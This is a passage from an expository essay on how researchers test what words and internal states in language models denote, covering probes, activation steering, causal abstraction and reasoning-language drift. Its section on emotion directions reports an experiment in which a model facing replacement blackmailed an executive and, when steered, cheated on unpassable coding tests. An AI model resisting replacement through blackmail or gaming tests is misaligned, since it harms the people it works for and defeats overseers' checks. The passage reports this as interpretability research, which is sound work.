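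Their measure was AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe for full correctness reached 0.83, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. Probes also predicted the outcome of later edits better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead.

These results suggest that the hidden states contain information about whether the code works, but the shuffled labels are a weak control, because they would give 0.50 even if the real probe were reading a record of the conversation. The models run tests and read the output, so a hidden state may reflect a message that the tests passed rather than anything the model worked out about what the code does. Predictions about later edits could depend partly on signs that a task is easy. A closer equivalent of Jin and Rinard's test would change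 what some operation in the code does, run the tests again and train new probes on the new results.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) runs a similar test on large models' answers instead of their hidden states. It keeps the programs the same, gives the models altered rules for what the symbols mean, and checks whether they follow those rules. The models tended to use the meanings they had already learned. This shows that they strongly associate the symbols with their usual meanings, but not whether their hidden states track what a program does.

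### Tracking a feature across environments

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Stuart Armstrong proposes a simple standard for saying that something inside a system stands for a feature of the world. An internal variable X is a symbol for a feature F in a set of environments if knowing X allows someone to predict F well in those environments. One way to measure this is mutual information, the number of bits by which X reduces uncertainty about F:

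I(X; F) = H(F) − H(F | X)

Armstrong gives the example of a network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. If half the pictures show cats, the network's output carries one bit about whether the animal is a cat and one bit about whether it is black. He argues that, within those pictures, it makes no sense to ask which of the two the output stands for. If the tester then adds equal numbers of white cats and black dogs, and the output follows colour, it still carries one bit about colour but none about the kind of animal.

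A thermostat shows why the claim must specify a set of environments. The thermostat's internal variable matches the temperature in a laboratory, but if the thermometer ends up in the sun in a house, or someone replaces its wire, the variable matches the current in the wire better than the temperature. A person who wants the right temperature can move the thermometer into the shade, so their estimate stays accurate in more environments. Armstrong adds that we can fault a system for not tracking a feature in an environment only if the feature is well defined there.

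Under Armstrong's standard, "The probe finds the object's position in 90% of texts" is a claim about texts like the ones tested. The tester should add stories with three boxes, two swaps or a character who lies about the teacup, and report each result separately. Silva and colleagues ran this kind of check and found that probes trained on one collection of software tasks still worked on another without retraining.

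The standard doesn't specify where the variable must come from. With a thermostat, the tester can point to a wire, but a probe's output is a variable the tester constructed. Imagine an agent that feels fear and disgust together when, and only when, it gets cold. It has internal states for fear and for disgust, but none for cold. An observer can treat "fear plus disgust" as a single feature, call it "cold", and use it to predict the temperature correctly. By Armstrong's standard, this "cold" is a well-grounded symbol, even though the agent has no concept of cold.

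A probe can do the same thing as the observer. If fear and disgust are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, a linear probe only has to check whether their sum is more than 1.5. It would be perfectly accurate, and the agent's two states together really do carry information about the temperature. But the probe, which is part of the measuring instrument, is what combines the states and names the result. The tester could look for cases where the agent feels both fear and disgust without being cold, for example by frightening it with something disgusting in a warm room. If the probe then reports "cold", it has been reading a combination of feelings that only happened to go with low temperatures.

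### What a positive result supports

Suppose the probe for the two boxes is right about 92% of new texts under the ordinary meanings, and a new probe reaches only 75% when "swaps" and "taps" exchange meanings. Suppose also that the gap remains with nonsense objects and in stories with new wording, and that the tester has checked that the hidden states record both verbs equally well. The tester can then report that the hidden states contain information about where the object is, and that the probe did not produce all of this information by interpreting the words itself. A correct answer to "Where is the teacup?" would show less, because the tester can learn little from the answer alone about what the model has stored.

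The tester can conclude less if the probe fails, because the probe may have been too simple or applied to the wrong layer, or the change of meaning may have been a mirror image.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model has a separate state for the object's position, as the case of "cold" shows, or that the model uses the information the probe reads. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) notes that an outside readout may recover an answer that the rest of the model cannot. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that the accuracy of grammar probes did not explain how well models did on grammar tests. A model could therefore have the teacup's position in its hidden state and still tell someone to look in the wrong box.

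## Intervening to see whether the model uses the denotation

If a probe finds a teacup's position in a model's hidden state, an intervention can test whether the model uses it. The tester changes the part of the hidden state that seems to represent the position, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares the new answers with the old ones. If the model uses that part to track the teacup, changing the encoded position from left to right should change what the model says about the teacup's location and very little else.

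### Predicting what should change

The tester should write down the expected answers before editing the model's state. Suppose a story puts a teacup in the left box and a fork in the right box, on a table with a window at its left end and a door at its right end. The tester then changes the model's state for the teacup's position from "left" to "right".

| Question | Answer before the edit | Predicted answer after it |
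|---|---|---|
| Which side is the teacup on? | left | right |
| Is the teacup nearer the window or the door? | window | door |
| Which side is the fork on? | right | right |
| How many boxes are there? | two | two |

An edit that just makes the model more likely to say "right" would also produce the predicted answer to the first question. The second question is a better test because the model has to combine the teacup's position with a fact about the room, and the answer contains neither "left" nor "right". If the answer about the fork changes too, the state may stand for which box is on the left rather than where the teacup is. The last question tests whether the model can still answer ordinary questions about the story.

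### Ablation, swapping and addition

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, (5, 1, 2), and the first two measure how strongly it represents "left" and "right". There are three common ways to edit it:

- Ablation removes a concept. Ablating "left" gives (0, 1, 2).
- Swapping replaces one value with another. Exchanging "left" and "right" gives (1, 5, 2).
- Addition strengthens a concept. Adding 3 units of "right" gives (5, 4, 2).

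In a real model, a single number rarely represents just one concept, so researchers usually look for a direction v, a pattern across thousands of numbers. If v has length 1, ablation changes the hidden state h to h − (h · v)v. Addition, often called "steering", changes it to h + αv, where α sets the strength.

A tester can also run the model on a second story in which the teacup is on the right, save the hidden state, and use it to replace the state at the matching point while the model processes the first story. Copying the whole state also brings over everything else it encodes about the second story, so the tester may prefer to copy only the part that seems to represent position.

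Ablation shows whether the model depends on a state, but it gives less evidence about what the state stands for. If the model can no longer locate the teacup, it may have lost the teacup's position or lost track of which object the question is about. Swapping the state for a different one is more informative because, if the state stands for the teacup's position, we can predict which wrong answer the model will give.

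### The average causal effect

Without an intervention, a state can match the model's answers perfectly and still have no influence on them, because the words of the story affect both. Setting the state by hand breaks this connection. Let Yᵢ(right) be the probability that the model answers "door" to the second question about story i when the tester sets the state to "right", and let Yᵢ(left) be the probability when the tester sets it to "left". Over n stories, the average causal effect is

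ACE = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(right) − Yᵢ(left)]

The following figures are invented.

| Story | State set to "right" | State set to "left" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The differences add up to 2.0, so the average causal effect is 0.5. The tester should also calculate this average for the unrelated questions and for an edit of the same size in a random direction. If the random edit also produced an effect of 0.4, most of the 0.5 would be unrelated to the teacup's position. The individual differences matter too, because the edit did nothing in story 3, and effects in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. Quigley and Maynard make a similar comparison in their audit of a simulated agent, measuring its success with a mechanism switched on and off.

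### Beakers and Othello boards

In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas edited a language model's representations of the states of objects described in a text. Some of their texts were instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. They took one text in which someone empties the first beaker and another in which someone empties the second, then replaced the model's hidden states for the second beaker in the first text with those from the second text. Neither text described two empty beakers, but after the edit the model tended to write instructions that made sense if both were empty.

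In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid and turn over their opponent's. They gave the model neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but a nonlinear probe could recover from its hidden states which squares held black and white discs. When they edited the hidden states so that the probe read a different colour on one square, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so the result is hard to explain as memory of past games.

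The following year, Neel Nanda and others found that a linear probe worked well on the same model if they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. The first probe had recovered the board correctly, but its labels didn't match the way the model stored it. A tester who fails to find a state for a concept may likewise be looking for the wrong concept. These experiments also had an advantage over most semantic tests, because the researchers could work out the correct state of every square or beaker.

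### The state behind an unspoken word

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported similar edits in much larger models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they estimated how small changes to a hidden state affect the model's chance of saying that word, either immediately or later. They averaged these estimates over 1,000 ordinary texts to get one direction for each word at each layer. The direction for "spider" is therefore connected to the word "spider" by construction, but the researchers still had to find out whether the model also uses that direction when it doesn't say "spider".

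The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model completed it with "8", and the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers although the word appears in neither the text nor the answer. When they swapped the values for "spider" and "ant", the model answered "6". On 50 questions with an unstated step like this one, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

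The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers, for example "8" and "6", at different depths in the network. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then computes the number of legs.

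A state that stands for France should be useful for many questions about France. The researchers tested this with sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, using the same swap for every question. Exchanging "France" and "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures involved words whose directions were only weakly active before the swap, so the model may have been using some other state for those concepts.

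The edits also showed that a model can use separate states to name something and to act on it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it read the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
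| Name the currency used before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway (after the researchers insert a French sentence) | yes | yes |

The pattern was much the same in eight passages. The state behind the word "Spanish" determined what the model said about the language, but something else determined which language it wrote in. Similarly, when the model counted the characters in a line, an edit that moved counts in the forties into the sixties changed the length it reported from 46 to 65, but not where it broke its lines. Testing only what a model says about a passage's language or a line's length would therefore reveal little about how the model uses either.

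The researchers then ablated the ten most active word directions at each point in the text, excluding those for words the model was about to say. Under the heaviest ablation, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a review was positive hardly changed. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a model can recall simple facts without these states. That seems to depend on the question format, because scores fell sharply on trivia questions without a list of options.

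The main result for a semantic test is that the state that disposes a model to say "spider" is often the one it uses to work out facts about spiders. A probe can't establish such a close connection between a word and a state. But the model's answers, such as the number of legs, the capital and the currency, are all words, so the experiments don't show whether it would apply "spider" to the right animals. Testing that still requires sorted cases.

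### States for emotion words

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied words whose denotations are harder to check. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. To get a direction for "desperate", they averaged the model's hidden states over the stories for that word, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in unemotional text. They made a direction for every other word in the same way.

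The directions responded to situations as well as to emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user writes in a cheerful tone that their pain has gone after taking some Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the direction for "terrified" became more active in the later layers.

To test whether the model used these states, the researchers had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then added an emotion direction wherever the text named one of 32 activities and left the other 32 unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the edited activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points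 means winning about 77% of comparisons. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a direction had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the direction's activation had predicted the model's preferences before any edit.

In a second experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues had an early version of Sonnet 4.5 act as an email assistant at an invented company. The model learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair.

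| Edit | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

Adding "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% with no edit to 72%, an average causal effect of 0.50. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. The state could also influence the model without showing in its words. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they added it, but a transcript they examined after adding it contained no clear sign of desperation.

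These results support the view that the word "desperate" matches a state that affects the model much as we would expect from the word. They don't show that the assistant is desperate when this state is active. The directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, whether it was the user's, a fictional character's or the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect an emotion that a speaker has throughout a conversation. It did much better than chance on their own dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most contained little recognizable emotion. So if the assistant wrote "I feel desperate", these experiments wouldn't establish whose desperation the state represented.

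The evidence a tester needs also depends on which denotation they intend. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that human emotions reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and that the evidence from Claude shows changes in output without that wider reorganization. A tester who wants "desperate" to pick out characters that readers would call desperate can use Sofroniew and colleagues' results as evidence, but one who wants it to pick out a human-like emotion in the model would need different evidence. Rhee likewise counts such directions as indirect support for a derivative kind of reference but not for human reference.

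### Conditions for calling a state a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for saying that a model's state represents a property. Applied to the teacup, they are:

- Information: the state carries information about where the teacup is.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
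- Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about where the teacup is.

A probe can provide evidence for the first condition, and an intervention for the second. The third condition distinguishes a representation from a state that merely varies with its causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that compares facial expressions and has a state that normally indicates that two expressions are the same. If the network is in that state when the expressions differ, and then gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that the state misrepresents the faces and that this helps explain the mistake.

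A tester can check such an explanation by intervening. The tester collects stories in which the model gives the wrong position for the teacup and a probe also reads the wrong position, then sets the state to the true position. If the answers become correct, the wrong state probably caused the mistakes. If they don't, the model may have gone wrong later, or the probe may have found a state that the model doesn't use.

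Deciding what counts as an error can be difficult. Suppose the state for a teacup on the right also appears when a mug is on the right. The state may be misrepresenting the mug, or it may correctly represent "a teacup or a mug". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories that explain content by its causes. One answer is that the state's content depends on the history that gave the state its function. Another is that it depends on how later parts of the system use the state. If the state also leads the model to infer that the object has a saucer, that is some reason to think the state stands for a teacup. If the model draws only conclusions that are true of both teacups and mugs, its behaviour doesn't favour either interpretation. The tester can still count the state's appearance for a mug as an error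 relative to the intended interpretation.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) makes two objections to Harding's conditions. The first is that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so the possibility of error shouldn't be one of the conditions. The second is that the conditions establish only that a model represents a property for a particular task, and this narrower claim explains less. The second objection has some force, since people expect a representation of Spanish to be useful for more than one purpose. But swapping "Spanish" and "French" affected some tasks and not others, so naming the tasks is more accurate than saying only that the model represents Spanish.

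### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Several edits together can test a whole account of how a model reaches its answer. For the two boxes, the model might read where the teacup starts, change sides if someone swaps the boxes, and answer from the result. Researchers call a match between a network and a simpler algorithm like this "causal abstraction". According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the central idea is that the two behave the same way under interventions. The tester replaces the result of the algorithm's second step with the result from another story, then makes the matching edit to the network. If the account is right, both should give the same new answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such edits on which the answers agree.

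To make a matching edit, the tester needs to know where the network stores the teacup's position. The tester usually trains an alignment map, which converts the hidden state into new numbers. Some of these are supposed to stand for the position. The tester replaces only those, converts the full set of numbers back into a hidden state and lets the network continue.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can match any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs give different hidden states, so a complicated enough map can identify the whole story from its hidden state, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce an edited state that makes the network give that answer. The map is then solving the problem itself, much as a powerful probe can compute the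 teacup's position from a record of the words.

They also showed that this can happen in practice. In one task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave a ball to" with the other person's name. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models, which had random internal numbers and could not do the task. On another task, nonlinear maps reached more than 80% accuracy in untrained networks.

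The usual reply is to restrict the maps before running the experiment. *Parasite Features* (2026), for example, defines a match relative to a chosen family of maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem doesn't arise if only linear maps are allowed. But they point out that networks may store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be. They also found that as models trained on the sentence task, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map needed is informative.

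A tester should therefore choose the family of maps in advance, train the map on some stories, and measure its accuracy on others. Repeating this on an untrained network shows how accurate the map can be on its own. If the accuracy is 95% on the trained model and 93% on the untrained one, the 95% is little evidence of what the trained model learned. The objection applies less to the experiments on Claude, because those researchers edited the models along fixed directions. They had calculated these directions from ordinary texts or emotional stories, without fitting them to the answers they hoped to produce.

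### When an edit has no effect, or the wrong one

A model may use the state even if editing it doesn't change the model's answers. For example, the model may store the teacup's position in two places, so that ablating either copy has no effect but ablating both would reduce its accuracy to chance. Later layers can also recompute the removed position from the original text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides evidence of this second problem. For 90 questions with an unspoken step, the researchers built another representation of the missing concept and divided it into a part that the word directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When they swapped the remainder again but held the concept's word directions at their original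 values, the rate fell to 6%. Much of the remainder's effect had apparently come from later layers converting it back into the word directions. A tester who edits a state in one layer should therefore check whether the old or new value reappears in later layers.

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason, by putting the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. In Sofroniew and colleagues' experiment, adding a little of the direction for "angry" increased the rate of blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which didn't count as blackmail. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. Someone who looked only at the rate could have wrongly concluded that a lot of anger makes the model safer.

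A report of the results should therefore include the strength of each edit. Sofroniew and colleagues measure strength relative to the average length of a hidden state. They used a strength of 0.05 for the edits in the blackmail table and 0.5 for the choices between activities, although they applied the larger edit only to the words that described the activities. The larger edit is weaker evidence about how much the state normally influences the model. A tester can try several strengths, read some of the model's answers in full, and compare each edit with a random one of the same size.

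Copying a state from another real story avoids extreme values, but the combination may still be unnatural. If the input still contains the words "the teacup is in the left box" while the hidden state places the teacup on the right, the two conflict, and the model's answer may depend on which it relies on more. The tester can reduce the conflict by editing the state at every later point where the model could look up the old position, or by copying from a story that differs from the first only in where the teacup ends up.

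## Checking new cases, new combinations and later training

The tableware shop's test has 240 scored photographs, and even a perfect score would only show how the model sorts those 240. If the shop has ten more untested items, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to divide them into cups and other things. Each way gives "cup" a different extension that fits the answers so far. Testing one of the ten items would halve the number of possible extensions. New stock keeps arriving, so the shop will never narrow them down to one, but it can still choose well which items to test next.

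### Choosing cases that separate the candidates

In 1982 Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Every sum they have done fits both addition and a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic concludes that nothing about the person's past settles which rule they meant by "plus". The more modest lesson for a tester is that a test can only rule out alternatives that give a different answer to at least one of its items. Further sums below 57 can't distinguish addition from quus, but 68 + 57 can, because addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. An answer of 125 would still fit a rule that departs from addition at 1,000.

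Hearing another thousand white rabbits called "gavagai" would not show whether the word means "rabbit" or "white rabbit". A tester can therefore list the wrong extensions that seem most likely and look for items on which they differ from the intended one.

| Item | Intended "cup" | Anything with a handle | Anything on a saucer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacup on a saucer | yes | yes | yes |
| Teacup without a saucer | yes | yes | no |
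| Measuring cup with a handle | no | yes | no |

However many teacups on saucers the shop adds, they can't distinguish these three extensions. One teacup without a saucer and one measuring cup can.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used this method to test the claim that small language models plan. They trained models on invented arithmetic problems in which some quantities depend on others. The models wrote out their working before each answer, and the working usually contained only the quantities that the question needed. Earlier researchers had taken this as evidence of planning. But every training problem asked for the last quantity in a chain, so a model that always computed the whole chain would have produced the same working.

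To separate the two explanations, they kept the text of each problem and asked about a different quantity. Among correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities the models computed were on the chain to the original question, although only 18–28% of the unnecessary quantities available were on it. The models had evidently learned something about where chains usually end. But over 90% of the correct answers had no unnecessary steps, so the models did not compute the whole chain every time.

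A tester also needs a random sample, because nobody can list every wrong extension in advance. A model with an error rate of 1% would get all 300 items in a random sample right only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. A perfect score on 300 items is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 1% for items from the same source, but much weaker evidence about a new supplier's stock.

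### Six words and eight commands

A model can interpret two words correctly separately and still misinterpret them together. Quigley and Maynard show this with a small neural network that moves to points on a ten-by-ten plane. Its six words are RED and BLUE, which stand for landmarks at (8, 8) and (2, 2), and NORTH, SOUTH, EAST and WEST, which each stand for a step of length 1. RED NORTH therefore means the point (8, 9).

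Two colours and four directions make eight commands. Quigley and Maynard trained the network on six of them, rewarding it for getting close to its target, and withheld BLUE EAST and RED WEST. They counted a command as successful if the network ended up within 0.5 of the target.

The network did well on single words, where its largest error was 0.098, for WEST. Its errors on the six trained commands were all below 0.08. It was off by 0.318 on BLUE EAST, which was within the tolerance, but by 0.580 on RED WEST, which it failed.

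| Point or step | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Target for RED WEST | (7, 8) |
| Network's RED | (8.034, 7.955) |
| Network's WEST | (−1.077, −0.062) |
| Sum of the network's RED and WEST | (6.957, 7.893) |
| Network's RED WEST | (7.518, 8.260) |

The sum of the network's own meanings for the two words is only 0.115 from the target, so the network would have succeeded by adding them. Instead it went about half a step west of its position for RED and drifted north. More practice with "WEST" alone would probably not fix this, because the error arose when the network combined the words. The network may have memorized the trained pairs, but Quigley and Maynard did not test that explanation.

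They also trained a network of the same design on the correct coordinates instead of rewards. It passed both withheld commands, with errors of 0.458 and 0.337, but like the network trained on rewards, it had not learned to add. Its positions were 0.458 and 0.334 away from the sums of its own words on the withheld commands, compared with at most 0.057 on the trained ones. With a tolerance of 0.1, both networks would have passed all the trained commands and failed both withheld ones. They trained each network only once, so the difference between the two could be chance, but both did much worse on new combinations than on trained ones.

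### Switching off a word and disturbing a state

Quigley and Maynard checked whether the rewarded network used the second word of a command by making it stop after the first. RED NORTH then produced the same position as RED. The seven commands that had succeeded now failed, and RED WEST still failed, so the success rate fell from 7/8 to 0, an average causal effect of 0.875.

The effect is below 1 only because RED WEST was already failing. Every target is one step from its landmark, which is twice the tolerance, so a network that stopped at the landmark would fail every command. The intervention therefore shows that the network needs the second word, but gives little information about how accurately the network uses that word.

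A separate test measured how far a small disturbance of the hidden state could move the network's position. The network multiplies the 64 numbers in its hidden state by fixed weights to get two coordinates. In the most damaging direction, the weights magnify a disturbance 1.680 times, so a disturbance of length 0.5 moves the position by 0.840. In 256 random directions, a disturbance of the same length moved it by an average of only 0.095. The gap is large because the two coordinates can respond to only two of the 64 independent directions, and a random disturbance falls mostly in the other 62.

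The worst disturbance would make any of the eight commands fail, while an average one would rarely matter. The average is more relevant if a tester is worried about random noise, and the worst case is more relevant if someone may be trying to mislead the system. But the worst hidden state may not correspond to any command a user could give, so a tester should also change the words in the commands, both in ways that preserve the meaning and in ways that alter it.

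### Phrases made from word vectors

Quigley and Maynard tried this on word2vec, an older system that gives each word a single fixed vector. They represented each adjective-noun phrase by adding the two words' vectors. For each phrase, they made a variant with a synonym, one with an antonym and one that was unrelated. For "big dog", these could be "large dog", "small dog" and "wooden dog". The vectors passed if the synonym variant was most similar to the original, followed by the antonym variant and then the unrelated one.

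The vectors passed for 41.0% of the withheld phrases, compared with the one in six expected from a random order. Quigley and Maynard had withheld these adjectives only from the set they used to prepare the audit, and they don't know whether word2vec's training text contained the phrases. They also supplied the rule for combining the vectors. The 41.0% therefore can't be compared with the results for BLUE EAST and RED WEST, and it does not show that word2vec learned to combine words.

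Antonyms were a particular problem. Replacing a word with its antonym typically turned the phrase's vector by about 45 degrees, slightly less than the roughly 48 degrees for a synonym, even though only the antonym reversed the meaning.

Quigley and Maynard's typing-error test shows how excluding cases can distort a result. A single error usually turned a word into a string outside the vocabulary, and the procedure then dropped the word. After three errors, 62% of the phrases had no words left, and Quigley and Maynard excluded them from the main result. They measured change on a scale where 1 means that the vector points the opposite way. The median change among the remaining phrases rose only from 0.241 after one error to 0.245 after three. Counting the excluded phrases as complete failures would have raised the median after three errors to 1.

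As a control, they shuffled the vectors among single words. The original vectors matched people's judgments about which of two word pairs was more closely related 78.7% of the time. The shuffled vectors matched them 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, so the match depends on which vector belongs to which word. But this control didn't involve phrases, so it doesn't strengthen the 41.0% result.

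A tester who cannot search a large model's training text can create combinations that are almost certainly new. For example, the shop could invent the word "dax" for a blue and yellow glaze, define it in the question, and ask the model to pick out the dax cup from photographs of a dax cup, a dax bowl and a plain cup.

### When the sentence describes something unlikely

Familiar combinations can also hide mistakes, because a model may choose the likely meaning without using the grammar. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", it could guess who chased whom because dogs often chase cats. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) compares sentences like this with ones that describe unlikely events, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." Its test set has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences, with up to six clauses nested inside one another.

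Three models that answered without step-by-step reasoning correctly answered 78.8% of questions such as "What did the cat do?" about plausible sentences and 51.2% about implausible ones. The table shows how one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did on the easy questions, which asked what someone did or who did it.

| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
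|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap on these questions. But on the medium questions, which asked how many characters a sentence mentions or what "the entity that was chased" did, Claude with reasoning scored 84.1% for plausible sentences and 71.0% for implausible ones at the deepest level. The three models without reasoning did worse on plausible sentences than implausible ones (14.8% correct versus 20.4%) when asked about the consequences of a character's involvement, perhaps because they answered from a familiar story instead of the sentence.

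These figures are more informative than the paper's headline result, a median gap of up to 26.8 percentage points. Averaged over the three models and all question types, the gap was only a little over nine points even at the deepest level.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from plausibility. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, but an algorithm made the implausible ones by moving verbs from one noun to another, which produced strings such as "trumpeted at echolocated roared". A reader might struggle with these even if the events they described were plausible. Madhusudan and colleagues found no consistent effect of plausibility in 24 people, but only three people saw each sentence. A cleaner comparison would use the same words in both sentences, such as "the cat that the dog chased" and "the dog that the cat chased".

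The shop could do the same with a photograph of a cup on a saucer and one of a saucer on a cup. If the model labels both "a saucer on a cup", it has recognized the objects but not accounted for how the phrase relates them.

### Word use in reasoning text

Developers often train a model further after testers have examined it, which may change what a word denotes. The risk depends partly on what the new training rewards. Many models write out their working before they answer, and a common form of reinforcement learning rewards them only for the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this allows the language of the working to move arbitrarily far from human language.

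Write x for the question, z for the working and y for the right answer. Training tries to increase the model's probability of giving the right answer,

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every possible working z. Suppose a model came to swap "left" and "right" throughout its working, and also reversed how it used the two words when it chose its answer. The same products would then belong to different workings, and the sum would not change. As with Putnam's permutation, the reward would be the same before and after the swap. Training on worked examples is different because it also rewards the model for predicting the words of the working, and Sullivan and Koller prove that this limits how far the language can drift.

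Their proof shows that drift can happen, but not how often it changes what words denote. Their measure compares the probabilities of whole texts, so it would also register a change in style that left every word's denotation the same. In their one example of a change in reference, a small model trained this way confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, cite a 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 developed hard-to-read terms that became more frequent during reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment in which removing illegible passages from models' working made them perform considerably worse. This suggests that the passages were useful to the models, but not that an odd term refers to the same thing each time. To check that, a tester could collect passages containing the term, replace it with an ordinary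 word that seems to fit, and see whether the models' answers change. If the same ordinary word leaves the answers unchanged in every passage but other words don't, the two terms probably have much the same use.

A correct answer is weak evidence that the words in a model's working denote what we intend. A program could check every step that Puduppully and colleagues' models wrote. They trained their main model on correct working for problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with faulty working, but at 23 operations, 31.6% did. Of the 750 correct answers with faulty working at 23 operations, 384 had working that passed the checks on form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared it with the problem. In nearly all of these, a step used the wrong quantity.

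In one of their examples, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands. To find the number of organs in a manatee, the model should add the number of salivary glands to the number of another organ. If it uses the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it still gets the right total because both are 21. The tester could expose the mistake by changing one of the two numbers.

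Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on working copied from unrelated problems. These models got 81.7% of problems with up to 15 operations right, although all of their working named quantities from other problems. A model that gave only answers scored 87.6%, so the copied working apparently didn't help. But when they scrambled roughly the first 30% of each training example, the model got 74.9% of 15-operation problems right, compared with 24.7% for the model that gave only answers. The later sentences were intact, so the benefit may have come from words used in the normal way.

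The models were small and were trained from scratch on artificial problems, without reinforcement learning, so the percentages are weak evidence about large reasoning models. But anyone who relies on the words in a model's written reasoning needs to test those words separately from the answers.

### Re-testing a word

Kou and colleagues studied how training changes the use of "wait", which reasoning models often write before they recheck a step. "Wait" doesn't denote an object or a set of cases here, but readers take it as a sign that the model may have found a mistake. To test this, the researchers gave models pairs of partial solutions that were identical except that one contained an arithmetic error. They counted how often "wait", or a similar expression such as "hmm", appeared within the next two sentences. A hit is a response to an error, and a false alarm is a response to a correct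 solution. They then calculated

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

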